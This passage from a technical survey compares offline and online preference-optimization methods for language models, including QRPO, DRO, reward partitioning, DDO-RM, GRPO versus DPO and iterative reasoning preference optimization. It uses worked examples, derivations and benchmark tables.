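
To use the method, a developer first samples some responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them. These reference rewards determine the quantile of each training response. Training then minimizes

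[ quantile − β log Z − β · log-ratio ]²

on one response at a time. The training responses can come from any source, including the reference sample itself.

Sampling error now enters through the quantile, where it matters much less. With n reference responses, the estimate of a quantile q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For 20 reference responses, that is at most 0.11, which shifts a target log-ratio by about 1.1 at β = 0.1.

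### The four programs as a reference sample

Suppose programs A, B, C and D are four samples from a model that could have written many others. Each is used both as a training response and as part of the reference sample. The table compares their targets at β = 0.1 with the exact targets from the first section, where the raw scores were the rewards and these were the only possible programs.

| Response | Score | Target log-ratio from scores | Quantile | Target log-ratio in QRPO |
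|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | −4.9 | 0.50 | −2.7 |
| D | 0 | −8.9 | 0.25 | −5.2 |

A's target probability is 10 times its old one, while B's is 18% lower. B passes nine of ten tests and beats half the sample, but at this β only the top 23% of the reference model's responses should gain probability, and B's quantile of 0.75 is just below the threshold of 0.77. Probabilities must sum to one, so the best responses can only make large gains if the rest lose probability.

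The threshold depends on β. At β = 1 it is 0.54, so B would gain probability. At β = 0.01 only the top 5% of responses gain probability, and at β = 0.001 only the top 1% do. Matrenok and colleagues compare the optimal policy to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. At β = 0.1, QRPO therefore trains the model to produce in one attempt roughly what best-of-11 sampling would produce.

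Four samples are too few for reliable targets. A has a quantile of 1 only because none of the other three scored higher. On average, the best of four random responses is at the 0.8 quantile of everything the model could write, and a quantile of 0.8 would give A a target log-ratio of 0.3 instead of 2.3.

The formula for Z also fails if the four programs are the only possible ones, because A can't become 10 times as likely when it starts at 25%. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give a version that counts how often each value occurs. With this version, the threshold for the four programs is 0.87, and A gets 92% of the probability and B 7.5%. With the original scores, the optimal policy gave them 73% and 27%.

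### What the quantile discards

The difference between 73% and 92% arises because quantiles don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. A passes one more test than B, and B passes five more than C, but the target log-ratios of neighboring programs always differ by 2.5. In this respect, QRPO uses only the information in a ranking. It also shares an advantage of rankings, since adding ten easy tests, which distorted REBEL's targets in the previous section, leaves every quantile unchanged.

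Converting rewards to quantiles also discards how good the responses are overall. If the four programs had passed 3, 2, 1 and 0 tests, their quantiles would not change, and A would still have a target of 10 times its old probability despite failing seven tests. A quantile only shows how a response ranks against the reference model's other attempts at the same prompt, although Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as learning from absolute rewards.

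A developer therefore still needs other responses to each prompt and a way to score them, even though QRPO's loss doesn't use a second response. This is easy with a reward model or a test suite, but not with a log of user clicks.

A developer can partly reshape the rewards by applying a function to the quantiles. One such function turns the even spread back into a bell curve, and Z still has an exact formula. But the function is the same for every prompt, so it can't restore the particular gap between B and C. Matrenok and colleagues also prove that when β is small, the choice among a broad class of increasing functions barely affects the optimal policy, apart from rescaling β.

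### Results on chat

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. They trained 225 models with each method. The chat runs covered two starting models, two datasets, nine combinations of learning rate and β, and six ways of preparing the training data. They ran REBEL for a single round on stored responses, without the original method's repeated sampling.

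A reward model called ArmoRM supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL, and ranked most of the pairs for DPO and SimPO. The team used validation prompts to pick the best model for each method. The table shows the win rate of each selected model against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, corrected for length.

| Model and dataset | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
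| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO did best on Llama, where it beat DPO by 3 and 10 points. On Mistral it had no clear advantage. It tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback and led SimPO by 0.4 points on Magpie-Air. Without the length correction, DPO beat QRPO in both Mistral settings, 49.8% to 46.6% and 39.0% to 36.7%.

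These results are limited evidence of the value of detailed scores, because training used only a few quantile values. For Magpie-Air, the team sampled only one reference response per prompt from the reference model, so every quantile was either 1 or 0, depending on whether the training response scored at least as well as that sample. The 50.6% in the first row therefore came from training on binary labels. For UltraFeedback, they used three reference responses per prompt, which allows four quantile values.

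One reference response was enough there because a stronger model had written the training responses. Most of them were far better than what the reference model usually produces, so sampling more reference responses would hardly have changed their quantiles. When the reference model wrote the training responses itself, performance rose steadily with the number of reference rewards.

The best chat results also came with a very small β, 0.0003, which puts the threshold at 0.998. With one reference response, a winning response starts 0.002 above the threshold and a losing one starts 0.998 below it, so the first update pushes the loser down about 400 times as hard as it pushes the winner up. The exact value of Z matters little here because training almost entirely makes worse responses less likely.

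QRPO can therefore lower the probability of good responses, much as likelihood displacement does in DPO. On a set of preference pairs, the better responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the better responses gained probability and the worse ones lost it, as expected from the threshold of 0.77. At β = 0.01 and below, both lost probability. QRPO's targets at least determine how far each response's probability should fall, but they don't control which responses gain the probability they lose.

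Matrenok and colleagues observed that models trained with a small β improved quickly but later deteriorated sharply. For training that covers many tasks, they recommend a larger β and several rounds, with fresh samples and an updated reference policy in each. Updating the reference also keeps the quantiles informative, because if nearly all of an improved model's responses beat the old reference sample, their quantiles are all close to 1.

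### Results on LeetCode

For the LeetCode problems, the reward was the share of tests passed, usually out of about 100. The team avoided an all-or-nothing check because some tests cover edge cases that the problem statement doesn't specify, so a good program could fail one.

Llama was fine-tuned on a correct solution to each of about 2,600 problems, then used to sample 20 programs per problem. QRPO used 20 reference rewards for each problem, while the other methods used the programs in ten random pairs. The results are the average share of tests passed on new problems.

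| Training | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4. The standard deviations only reflect repeated sampling from one trained model per method, because the team couldn't afford to repeat the training. The final test set had just over 100 problems. The lead is encouraging, but another training run could plausibly shrink or reverse it.

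Matrenok and colleagues attribute the result to the information that the other methods lose when they turn scores into preferences. This loss doesn't explain why REBEL, which fits the exact difference between two scores, came out 4 points below DPO, which keeps only their order. Like DPO, QRPO ignores the size of score gaps, but it also uses each program's rank among 20 attempts, which may be more useful than the size of the gap.

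All the methods in this comparison trained offline, and the team left a comparison with online methods such as PPO or GRPO to future work. QRPO's 32.7% is therefore evidence that it can compete with other offline methods on a verifiable reward, but not that it matches online reinforcement learning.

### Length bias

Models trained on preferences tend to write long answers, partly because people and reward models often favor length. The developers of the reward model ArmoRM trained it to resist this bias, but Matrenok and colleagues suspected that the bias could return when someone reduces ArmoRM's scores to preferences.

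To test this, they measured how much longer each of a trained model's answers was than the reference model's usual answers to the same prompt, then compared the extra length with the implicit reward. For Llama trained on Magpie-Air with DPO, longer answers had higher implicit rewards. The trend was just as strong for SimPO, although its answers were shorter on average. REBEL and QRPO showed little or no trend.

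The researchers' explanation is that DPO and SimPO discard ArmoRM's scores, which include its correction for length. This fits REBEL, which uses the score differences, better than it fits QRPO, whose labels in this setting were yes-or-no comparisons with a single reference response. Something other than the precision of the scores probably contributed.

QRPO may still produce long answers even though its implicit reward shows no trend with length. Its Llama model trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it, a much larger drop than for any other method. This suggests that its answers were consistently long, which is compatible with the absence of a trend.

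### Direct reward optimization

An earlier method keeps the original rewards and learns the threshold. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed direct reward optimization (DRO) for logs in which each record holds one prompt, one response and one reward. It adds a second network, V(x), to predict β log Z(x), and trains both networks to minimize

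½ · [ r(x, y) − V(x) − β · log-ratio of y ]²

They prove that if the logged responses cover everything the reference policy can write, the loss reaches its minimum only at the optimal policy and the true threshold. This follows because probabilities must sum to one. For the four programs at β = 0.1, the true threshold is 0.893. If V were 0.1 too low, every log-ratio would have to be 1 too high for the loss to be zero, and the probabilities would sum to 272%.

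At the start of training, the best value for V is the average reward of the logged responses, which is 0.575 for the four programs. B's reward is above this, so the first updates make B more likely. As the policy improves, V rises toward 0.893 and B's probability falls almost back to its original value.

Real logs cover only a tiny part of what a model can write. Suppose the log for some prompt contains only program A. The loss is zero if V is 0.893 and A's log-ratio is 1.07, but also if V is 1.0 and A's probability doesn't change. With one response per prompt, V can reach a sensible value only by generalizing from similar prompts. DRO's experiments didn't test this case directly, because they used UltraFeedback, which has several responses to each prompt.

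Reinforcement learning algorithms also often subtract a baseline from the reward, but only to reduce noise. When responses come from the current policy, subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged. Richemond and colleagues point out that this isn't true for stored responses. Without V, if all rewards are positive, the first updates would raise the probability of every stored response, including the worst ones.

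The experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and PaLM 2 judged the responses. DRO's responses beat KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. KTO counted a response as desirable if its reward was above the batch average, so it had less information than DRO. The team tuned β only for KTO, but KTO did best at the highest value they tried, so a higher value might have improved its results.

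KTO and BCO share one reference point across prompts. Richemond and colleagues tested a similar simplification in DRO by making V a single number for the whole batch, and the win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%. The shared threshold still worked fairly well, though not as well as one for each prompt. Using one network for both the policy and V reduced the win rate much further, to 55.5%.

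DRO also gives each response one reward for the whole text. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that a developer with separate scores for each reasoning step would have to combine them, which loses the information about where the reasoning went wrong. The paper proposes an offline method that treats a response as a series of steps and can use a score for each one. QRPO has the same limitation as DRO, since a quantile also describes a whole response.

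### Reward partitioning

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* replaces DRO's second network with a calculation from the log. It estimates Z(x) by adding up, over all logged responses to a prompt,

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If the log contains every possible response, the estimate is exactly Z(x). Otherwise, it leaves out the missing responses, which for a language model hold nearly all the probability. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−30. A sum over a few such responses is far too small, which makes the threshold far too low and the target log-ratios far too high.

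Under this estimate, the target probabilities of the logged responses always sum to 100%. If a prompt has one logged response, its target probability is 100% whatever its reward, so even if the response has a terrible score, the loss is lowest when the model always writes it. If the log contains all four programs and each starts with a probability of 10^−30, the target probability of D, which fails every test, is still more than 10^25 times its starting value. Averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference policy would avoid this error, but it would bring back the noise described above.

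The reported results are nevertheless good. The method was tested on six models with 77 million to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o preferred its responses to DRO's in 84% to 90% of comparisons on held-out prompts from that dataset, but in only 53% to 59% on AlpacaEval, a different set of prompts, and 50% to 53% on the math problems of GSM8K. A method that mainly teaches a model to imitate the logged responses could produce this pattern, because imitation helps most on prompts from the same source as the training data.

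The paper also tests how much the estimate depends on the number of logged responses, and concludes that having fewer makes the model worse. Removing three quarters of them did lower GPT-4o's ratings. But removing one quarter raised GPT-4o's preference for the trained model over the supervised fine-tuned one for all six models, which is hard to explain if summing over more responses gives a better threshold.

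### DDO-RM

*DDO-RM* avoids the sum over all texts by considering only a small set of candidates. For each prompt, a reward model scores several responses. The method then calculates what share of the probability each candidate should have within the set:

target share ∝ current share × exp(η · reward / τ)

The current shares come from the policy's average log-probability per token. The step size η and the temperature τ control how strongly rewards change these shares. Dividing by the total over a few candidates takes almost no computation. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy between the target shares and the policy's shares, which is lowest when they match.

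For the four programs with equal starting shares and η/τ = 10, the targets are 73.0% for A, 26.8% for B, 0.2% for C and almost nothing for D. These numbers match the exact solution at β = 0.1, but here they only describe how the programs compare with each other and don't fix their total probability. All four programs could become less likely while their shares move as intended, just as both responses in a DPO pair can.

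The targets also change during training. Each update starts from the current shares, so once A has reached 73%, its next target is higher. The process ends only when the best candidate has a 100% share. A fixed reference policy, as in DPO or QRPO, would set a final target. Without one, the developer has to limit how far the shares shift through the step size and the length of training.

DDO-RM needs several scored responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't help with single responses either. With two responses, it is a soft-label loss for pairs. Only this case has experimental results so far, from training Pythia-410M, a very small model, on UltraFeedback. Averaged over three runs, the DDO-RM model ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 50% for guessing. The experiment measured how the models rank existing responses and didn't evaluate text they wrote.

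DDO-RM also learned from a reward model, while DPO had only the preference pairs. *DDO-RM* acknowledges this and says the fairest comparison is with PPO using the same reward model.

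## Verifiable rewards in GRPO, compared with DPO term by term

When a program can check answers, a developer doesn't need a stored set of responses, because the model can write new ones at every training step and the program can score them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works this way. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for a math model and later used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

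In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) distinguishes three kinds of check. A program can compare the final answer with a known solution, run code against tests, or test whether a response obeys a rule, such as a required format. Each check usually returns 1 or 0.

### From a checker to an update

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforces whatever does better than predicted. GRPO replaces the critic with the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, write out the steps. The current policy writes a group of K responses, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives each one a reward r. Each response then gets an advantage:

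advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the log-probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. The numbers below are for a group made up of the four programs.

| Reward | Average | Standard deviation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
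| Strict check | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Test scores | 0.575 | 0.402 | 1.06 | 0.81 | −0.43 | −1.43 |

With test scores, the advantages of neighboring programs differ by 0.25, 1.24 and 0.99. These gaps are proportional to the gaps in score (0.1, 0.5 and 0.4), so GRPO uses information that a DPO pair discards. But dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the overall scale. Scores of 1.00, 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90 would produce the same four advantages. If fifteen of sixteen programs pass 90 out of 100 tests and one passes 91, that one gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it alone had passed a strict check.

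A flawed response can also get a positive advantage, because advantages compare each response's score with the average for its group. If the policy writes only B, C and D, then with test scores B gets an advantage of 1.27 and becomes more likely, although it fails a test. A response that is alone in its group always has an advantage of zero, because its score is the average. A log with one scored response per prompt is therefore no more useful to GRPO than to DPO.

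Developers may take several gradient steps on one group of responses, so the policy drifts away from the version that generated them. For each token, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and clips that ratio. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token in a passing response stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a failing response stops contributing once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Clipping has no effect on the first step because every ratio is 1. GRPO can also include a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

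### The pass-or-fail case as a set of pairs

The link to DPO appears when the reward is 1 or 0. Leave out clipping and the KL term for now, and treat each response as a whole instead of token by token. Let p̂ be the share of the group that passes. The average reward is then p̂ and the standard deviation is √(p̂(1 − p̂)), which gives

advantage of a passing response = √((1 − p̂)/p̂)

advantage of a failing response = −√(p̂/(1 − p̂))

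On the first step after sampling, GRPO's update is the average over the group of each advantage times the gradient of that response's log-probability. Passing responses make up a share p̂ of the group, so together they contribute p̂ · √((1 − p̂)/p̂) times their average gradient, and this factor simplifies to √(p̂(1 − p̂)). The failing responses make up a share 1 − p̂ and contribute the same factor with a minus sign. The whole update is therefore

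√(p̂(1 − p̂)) · [ average ∇ log π(passing) − average ∇ log π(failing) ]

The average of ∇ log π over the passing responses minus its average over the failing responses equals the average difference over every pair of one passing and one failing response. With two passes and six failures, there are 12 such pairs. Training DPO on those pairs would use the same 12 differences, ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected), each multiplied by a weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that, for binary rewards and groups with both passes and failures, the GRPO and DPO updates consist of the same pairwise differences and differ only in their positive weights.

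At the start of DPO training, all pairs have the same weight, so the DPO and GRPO updates point in the same direction. Under the strict check, both methods push up the probability of A and push down the probabilities of B, C and D, each a third as strongly.

Li and colleagues derive the same pairwise form but argue that it makes too little use of the comparison between passing and failing responses. The comparison affects only the size of each push, because the model computes the probability of a passing response without the failing ones in its prompt. Their variant adds the failing responses to the prompt when it evaluates a passing one, and the passing responses when it evaluates a failing one, which raises scores on math benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.9 points. DPO could make the same change, since it also evaluates the chosen and rejected responses separately.

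### How the weights differ

Once the policy has moved away from the reference, the two methods weight the same pair differently.

| Term | DPO | GRPO, pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a pair | β · σ(−d), where d is the gap in implicit reward | depends on the share of the group that passes |
| Pairs from the same prompt | each has its own weight | all have the same weight in a fresh group |
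| Log-probability of a response | sum over its tokens | usually an average over its tokens |
| KL penalty | enters through the log-ratios | a separate term, or none |
| Responses | usually stored | written by a recent copy of the policy |

DPO's weight falls from β/2 toward zero as the policy separates the two responses. GRPO's factor of √(p̂(1 − p̂)) peaks at 0.5 when half the group passes, and falls to 0.33 when one in eight or seven in eight responses pass.

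Suppose the policy in the four-program example has learned to write A 99% of the time and writes the other three equally rarely. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight for the pair "A over D" is still 72% of its starting value, so DPO keeps updating the policy on a problem it has almost solved. In GRPO, 96% of newly sampled groups of four would contain only A, and those groups produce no update.

Conversely, DPO can nearly stop updating on a pair while the policy still fails the task. Suppose DPO has separated A from D by an implicit reward of 5, so that the pair's weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting value. The probability that D lost could have gone to E, a failing program that no stored pair contains. GRPO would sample E sooner or later and make it less likely.

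DPO's weight measures how well the policy separates two responses, while GRPO's measures how often the policy currently passes. In a newly sampled group, GRPO has no factor that shrinks as a pair becomes well separated, but it has less need for one because failures the policy has stopped writing no longer appear in the groups. If a developer takes further steps on the same group, the probability ratio changes the weights. As B, C and D become less likely, their ratios fall, which weakens the push against them. A's ratio rises, so the push in its favor would grow without clipping.

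Mroueh describes how the pass rate affects each response's advantage. If one response in eight passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven in eight pass, each success gets 0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore mostly reinforces rare successes on hard prompts and mostly penalizes rare failures on easy ones.

Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, which limits how far the theorem about shared directions applies in practice. Each token in a failing response of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a failing response of 100 tokens. DPO sums the log-probabilities, so each token counts equally whatever the length of the response. If the responses in a group differ in length, the GRPO update doesn't point in quite the same direction as DPO's, even on the first step.

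### The policy that GRPO aims for

With the KL term back in place, one can ask where GRPO would end up if it solved each round exactly. Mroueh derives the answer for a version without clipping that uses the policy's exact pass rate instead of an estimate from a group. The solution has the same form as in DPO, the reference policy reweighted by an exponential, except that the advantage replaces the reward. Passing and failing responses differ in advantage by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate in the previous round. After the next round, the odds of passing are

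odds under the reference policy × exp( 1 / (β · √(p(1 − p))) )

The KL-penalized objective behind DPO, applied directly to rewards of 1 and 0, multiplies the odds of a passing answer by exp(1/β). Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is never above 0.5, so the effective β is at most half of the stated one, and about a tenth of it at a pass rate of 1% or 99%.

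With the same reward and the same β, GRPO and DPO's objective have different optimal policies. Under the strict check, the reference policy writes A 25% of the time, and DPO's objective with β = 1 raises that to 48%. The first exact round of GRPO raises it from 25% to 77%, and repeated rounds bring it to about 81%, where it settles. Mroueh proves that any pass rate at which this process settles is above the reference policy's, provided the variance includes a small added constant to avoid division by zero.

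### Groups of two

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) claim in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is "secretly DPO". They call a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, whatever the exact weights. Both GRPO and DPO fit this definition. They attribute the remaining differences mainly to how each method gets its data, since GRPO trains online on however many passes and failures it samples, while DPO trains on fixed pairs.

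Wu and colleagues think the group in GRPO is useful mainly because it lets training compare successful programs with failed ones. This challenges the common explanation that a large group is valuable because its average reward accurately estimates the pass rate. Two programs that one model writes for the same task have a lot in common, such as the way they read the input, so their gradients overlap. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes much of the overlap and leaves a less noisy signal about what separates success from failure. If the two gradients have a correlation of 0.8 and the subtraction uses the best scaling, the variance falls by 64%.

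If GRPO needs only contrast between responses, two per prompt should be enough. In a group with one pass and one failure, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If both pass or both fail, the advantages are zero. Wu and colleagues found that models trained with groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of those trained with groups of sixteen, using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also found little effect of group size, though over a narrower range. GRPO with 8, 12 and 16 responses per prompt finished at 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

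Another result from Wu and colleagues implies that group size affects the average advantage as well as the noise. In a group of two, a passing response gets an advantage of 1 if its partner fails and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1 − p, where p is the probability that a response passes. In a very large group, it gets √((1 − p)/p).

| Pass rate | Average advantage of a pass, groups of two | Very large groups |
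|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 7.0 |

Compared with large groups, groups of two make the average update half as large on a prompt with a 50% pass rate and a seventh as large on a prompt with a 2% pass rate. This is because the average update from groups of two is the gradient of the pass rate, without the division by the standard deviation. The average direction for a single prompt is the same, so a higher learning rate could offset the smaller updates on that prompt. But no single learning rate can offset both a factor of two and a factor of seven, so small groups give relatively less weight to very hard and very easy prompts. The 98.1% figure suggests that this did little harm in these experiments.

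The experiments also use rewards of 1 and 0. With test scores as rewards, a group of two would lose the size of the gap between the scores. A and B would get advantages of +1 and −1, and so would A and D. The case for groups of two therefore doesn't extend to graded rewards, where they lose the same information as DPO pairs made from scores.

### Why the objectives are still not equivalent

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He designed an algorithm that rewrites a preference loss in a standard form. Two losses are equivalent if their standard forms match. A loss has a standard form only if it meets certain conditions, including that any extra weight on a pair depends only on the prompt. DPO meets this condition because its σ factor varies between pairs only through each pair's own margin, and Gaikwad counts that variation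 as part of the shape of the loss.

One example proves that GRPO fails the condition. In a group of two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, the advantages differ by 2.0. When the group also includes responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the advantages of the first two differ by about 0.9. The pair and the prompt are the same in both cases, so no fixed weight for the pair can match both differences. The effect is larger for programs A and B, whose advantages differ by 2.0 on their own and by 0.25 when C and D are in the group.

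The problem remains with pass-or-fail rewards. The advantages of a pass and a failure differ by 2.0 when one response in a group of two passes, by 2.3 when one in four does, and by 3.0 when one in eight does.

These results are compatible. Wu and colleagues and Truong and colleagues compare only which responses an update pushes up and down, so their results hold for any positive weights. Gaikwad also compares the weights. For a single group, the weight changes only the length of the step. Over thousands of prompts, the weights determine which prompts influence the model most, so a network that can't satisfy every prompt may end up with a different policy.

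Gaikwad's notion of equivalence is looser in another respect, because it puts DPO with a fixed soft label in the same class as ordinary DPO. The soft label gives each pair a finite target gap, while ordinary DPO with one-sided labels has no finite target. Two losses can therefore count as equivalent under his definition and still train a model differently, so his classification alone isn't enough to decide whether a developer can swap one method for another.

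DPO and GRPO share a direction only when both train on the same group of responses, and a stored set of pairs soon stops resembling what the current policy writes. Truong and colleagues conclude from their theorem that DPO preserves GRPO's direction while avoiding repeated sampling from the current policy. However, their own method, a more elaborate form of DPO for multi-step tasks, samples four fresh attempts at each question. The plain DPO version in their experiments scored below a GRPO-based method on all four benchmarks where they tested both.

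### Groups with identical rewards

If every response in a group passes, or every one fails, each reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) DPO can't use such a group either, because it contains no pair of one pass and one failure. GRPO's KL term still pulls the policy toward the reference, but this carries no information about the task. DPO has no equivalent pull here because its penalty enters only through pairs.

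For a prompt with pass rate p, the probability that a group of K responses contains at least one pass and one failure is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

At a pass rate of 2% and K = 8, this is 0.15, so about six groups in seven teach the model nothing.

| Pass rate | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 4% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At a pass rate of 2%, a developer would need 114 responses for a 90% chance of a group with both right and wrong answers. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates how a fixed group size wastes responses. With eight attempts per question, a hard question that the model would first solve on its tenth attempt contributes nothing to training, while an easier one yields both right and wrong answers within two to four attempts, which makes the rest unnecessary.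 A developer who samples responses to build DPO pairs faces the same trade-off.

On moderately difficult prompts, dividing the same number of responses into smaller groups produces more mixed groups, meaning groups with both correct and incorrect responses. With sixteen responses and a pass rate of 50%, one group of sixteen will almost certainly be mixed, while eight groups of two, each for a different prompt, will yield four mixed groups on average. This advantage nearly disappears on prompts that the model almost never gets right. At a pass rate of 2%, the large group is mixed 28% of the time, and the eight small ones yield an average of 0.31 mixed groups.

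Identical rewards within a group can be common. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO for 300 steps, using two prompts per step, sixteen answers per prompt and a reward of 1 or 0. Of the 600 groups, 234 (39%) had identical rewards and gave no gradient. Their own method, which doesn't use a checker and can learn from every prompt, scored higher than GRPO, and they attribute the difference to these lost groups.

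From the average pass rate alone, one would expect a much lower figure. Before training, the model answered 78% of GSM8K test questions correctly, and the training questions came from the same dataset. If it had a 78% chance on every question, only about 2% of groups of sixteen would have had identical rewards. But questions vary in difficulty and accuracy rises during training, so many of the 234 groups probably contained only correct answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe the run as small, and the share would change with harder questions or a stronger model.

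A graded reward can make some of these groups usable for training. If a group contains only B, C and D, all three get zero under the strict check, which leaves no difference in reward for GRPO or DPO to use. Their test scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0 produce three different advantages in GRPO, and a developer could also form three DPO pairs from them.

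## Verified answers turned into preference pairs

A developer can use a program that checks answers to make the preference pairs that DPO needs. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program checks the final answers, and the developer pairs a solution that passed with one that failed. After DPO training on these pairs, the new model can write the solutions for another round.

### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

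*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this approach on a large model. Repeated rounds of DPO had already improved chat models, but had brought only modest gains on reasoning tasks, and sometimes losses. The team trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.

In each round the model wrote 30 step-by-step solutions to every problem. A program compared each solution's final number with the dataset's answer and ignored the reasoning. The team added the dataset's human-written solution to the pool so that every problem had a correct one, and dropped problems without an incorrect one. They then made ten pairs for each remaining problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, which produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

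Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference policy. With d for the implicit reward of the correct solution minus that of the incorrect one, the loss for a pair was

−log σ(d) − α · log π(correct solution) / length of the correct solution

The first term is ordinary DPO, and the second is a supervised term that rewards the model for giving the correct solution high probability. The team set α to 1 and β to 0.1 on GSM8K.

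The table gives accuracy in percent. MATH consists of competition problems, and ARC-Challenge of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Supervised training on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with the supervised term, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
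| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

On GSM8K, adding the supervised term raised first-round accuracy by 11 points with the same pairs. Supervised training followed by plain DPO didn't match this gain, reaching only 60.3%. Supervised training alone wasn't enough either. It raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because they share so much text.

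New solutions from the updated model also helped more than extra pairs from the old one. Doubling the pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%.

The gains shrank with each round, and Pang and colleagues note that every round used the same problems. A model that improves on a fixed set of problems also has fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. In later rounds the team sampled more randomly, hoping to get enough wrong answers.

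A model can also guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and with four options it will be right a quarter of the time. Some of the solutions marked correct therefore contained bad reasoning, although accuracy still rose.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Qwen3-8B-Base, with about a ninth as many parameters, answered 78% of GSM8K questions correctly before the GRPO training described in the previous section.

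### Why a correct solution can lose probability

When Pang and colleagues trained with plain DPO on GSM8K, the gap in likelihood between correct and incorrect solutions kept growing, but the correct solutions themselves became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. On the other two datasets, the probability of correct solutions barely rose.

The DPO loss allows displacement, as the first section showed, but that doesn't explain why training would cause it. Suppose each response had its own adjustable score and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair would then change the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

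1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected)

which is always positive, so the chosen response would gain. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters, and a step that pushes one response down also moves others.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this in the simplest case, where each response is a single token. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

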